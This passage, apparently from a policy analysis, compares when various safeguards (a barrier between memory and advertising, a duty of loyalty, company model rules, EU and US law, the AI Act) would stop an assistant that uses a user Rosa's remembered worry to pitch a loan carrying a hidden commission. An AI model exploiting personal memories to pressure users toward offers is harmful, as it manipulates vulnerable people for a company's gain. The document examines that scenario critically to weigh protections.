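| Barrier between memory and advertising | When the company chooses an offer | Yes, unless Rosa mentions her worry again |
| Duty of loyalty | When the company designs the product and chooses an offer | Yes, if lawmakers adopt it and users can't waive it |
| Solove's limited licence | When the company relies on Rosa's switch | Probably, if courts adopt it |
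| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | When the model writes the pitch | They should remove the emotional pressure, but might leave the offer |
| EU lending law | Before Rosa signs | Only if she is unlikely to repay |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Once an authority investigates | Only if it can prove exploitation or manipulation, and likely significant harm |
| US law on unfair and deceptive practices | Usually after complaints | Not in time for Rosa, but the hidden commission makes a strong case |
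| Laws on companion chatbots | Never in this case | No |

The safeguards with the largest penalties mostly take effect after the assistant has used Rosa's worry, and perhaps after she has signed. They may still deter a company, but only if it expects an authority to find the pitch among millions of private conversations and prove what it did. The barrier would be much easier to enforce, because an authority would only have to check what data the advertising system can read, and could do so before the assistant offered anyone a loan.
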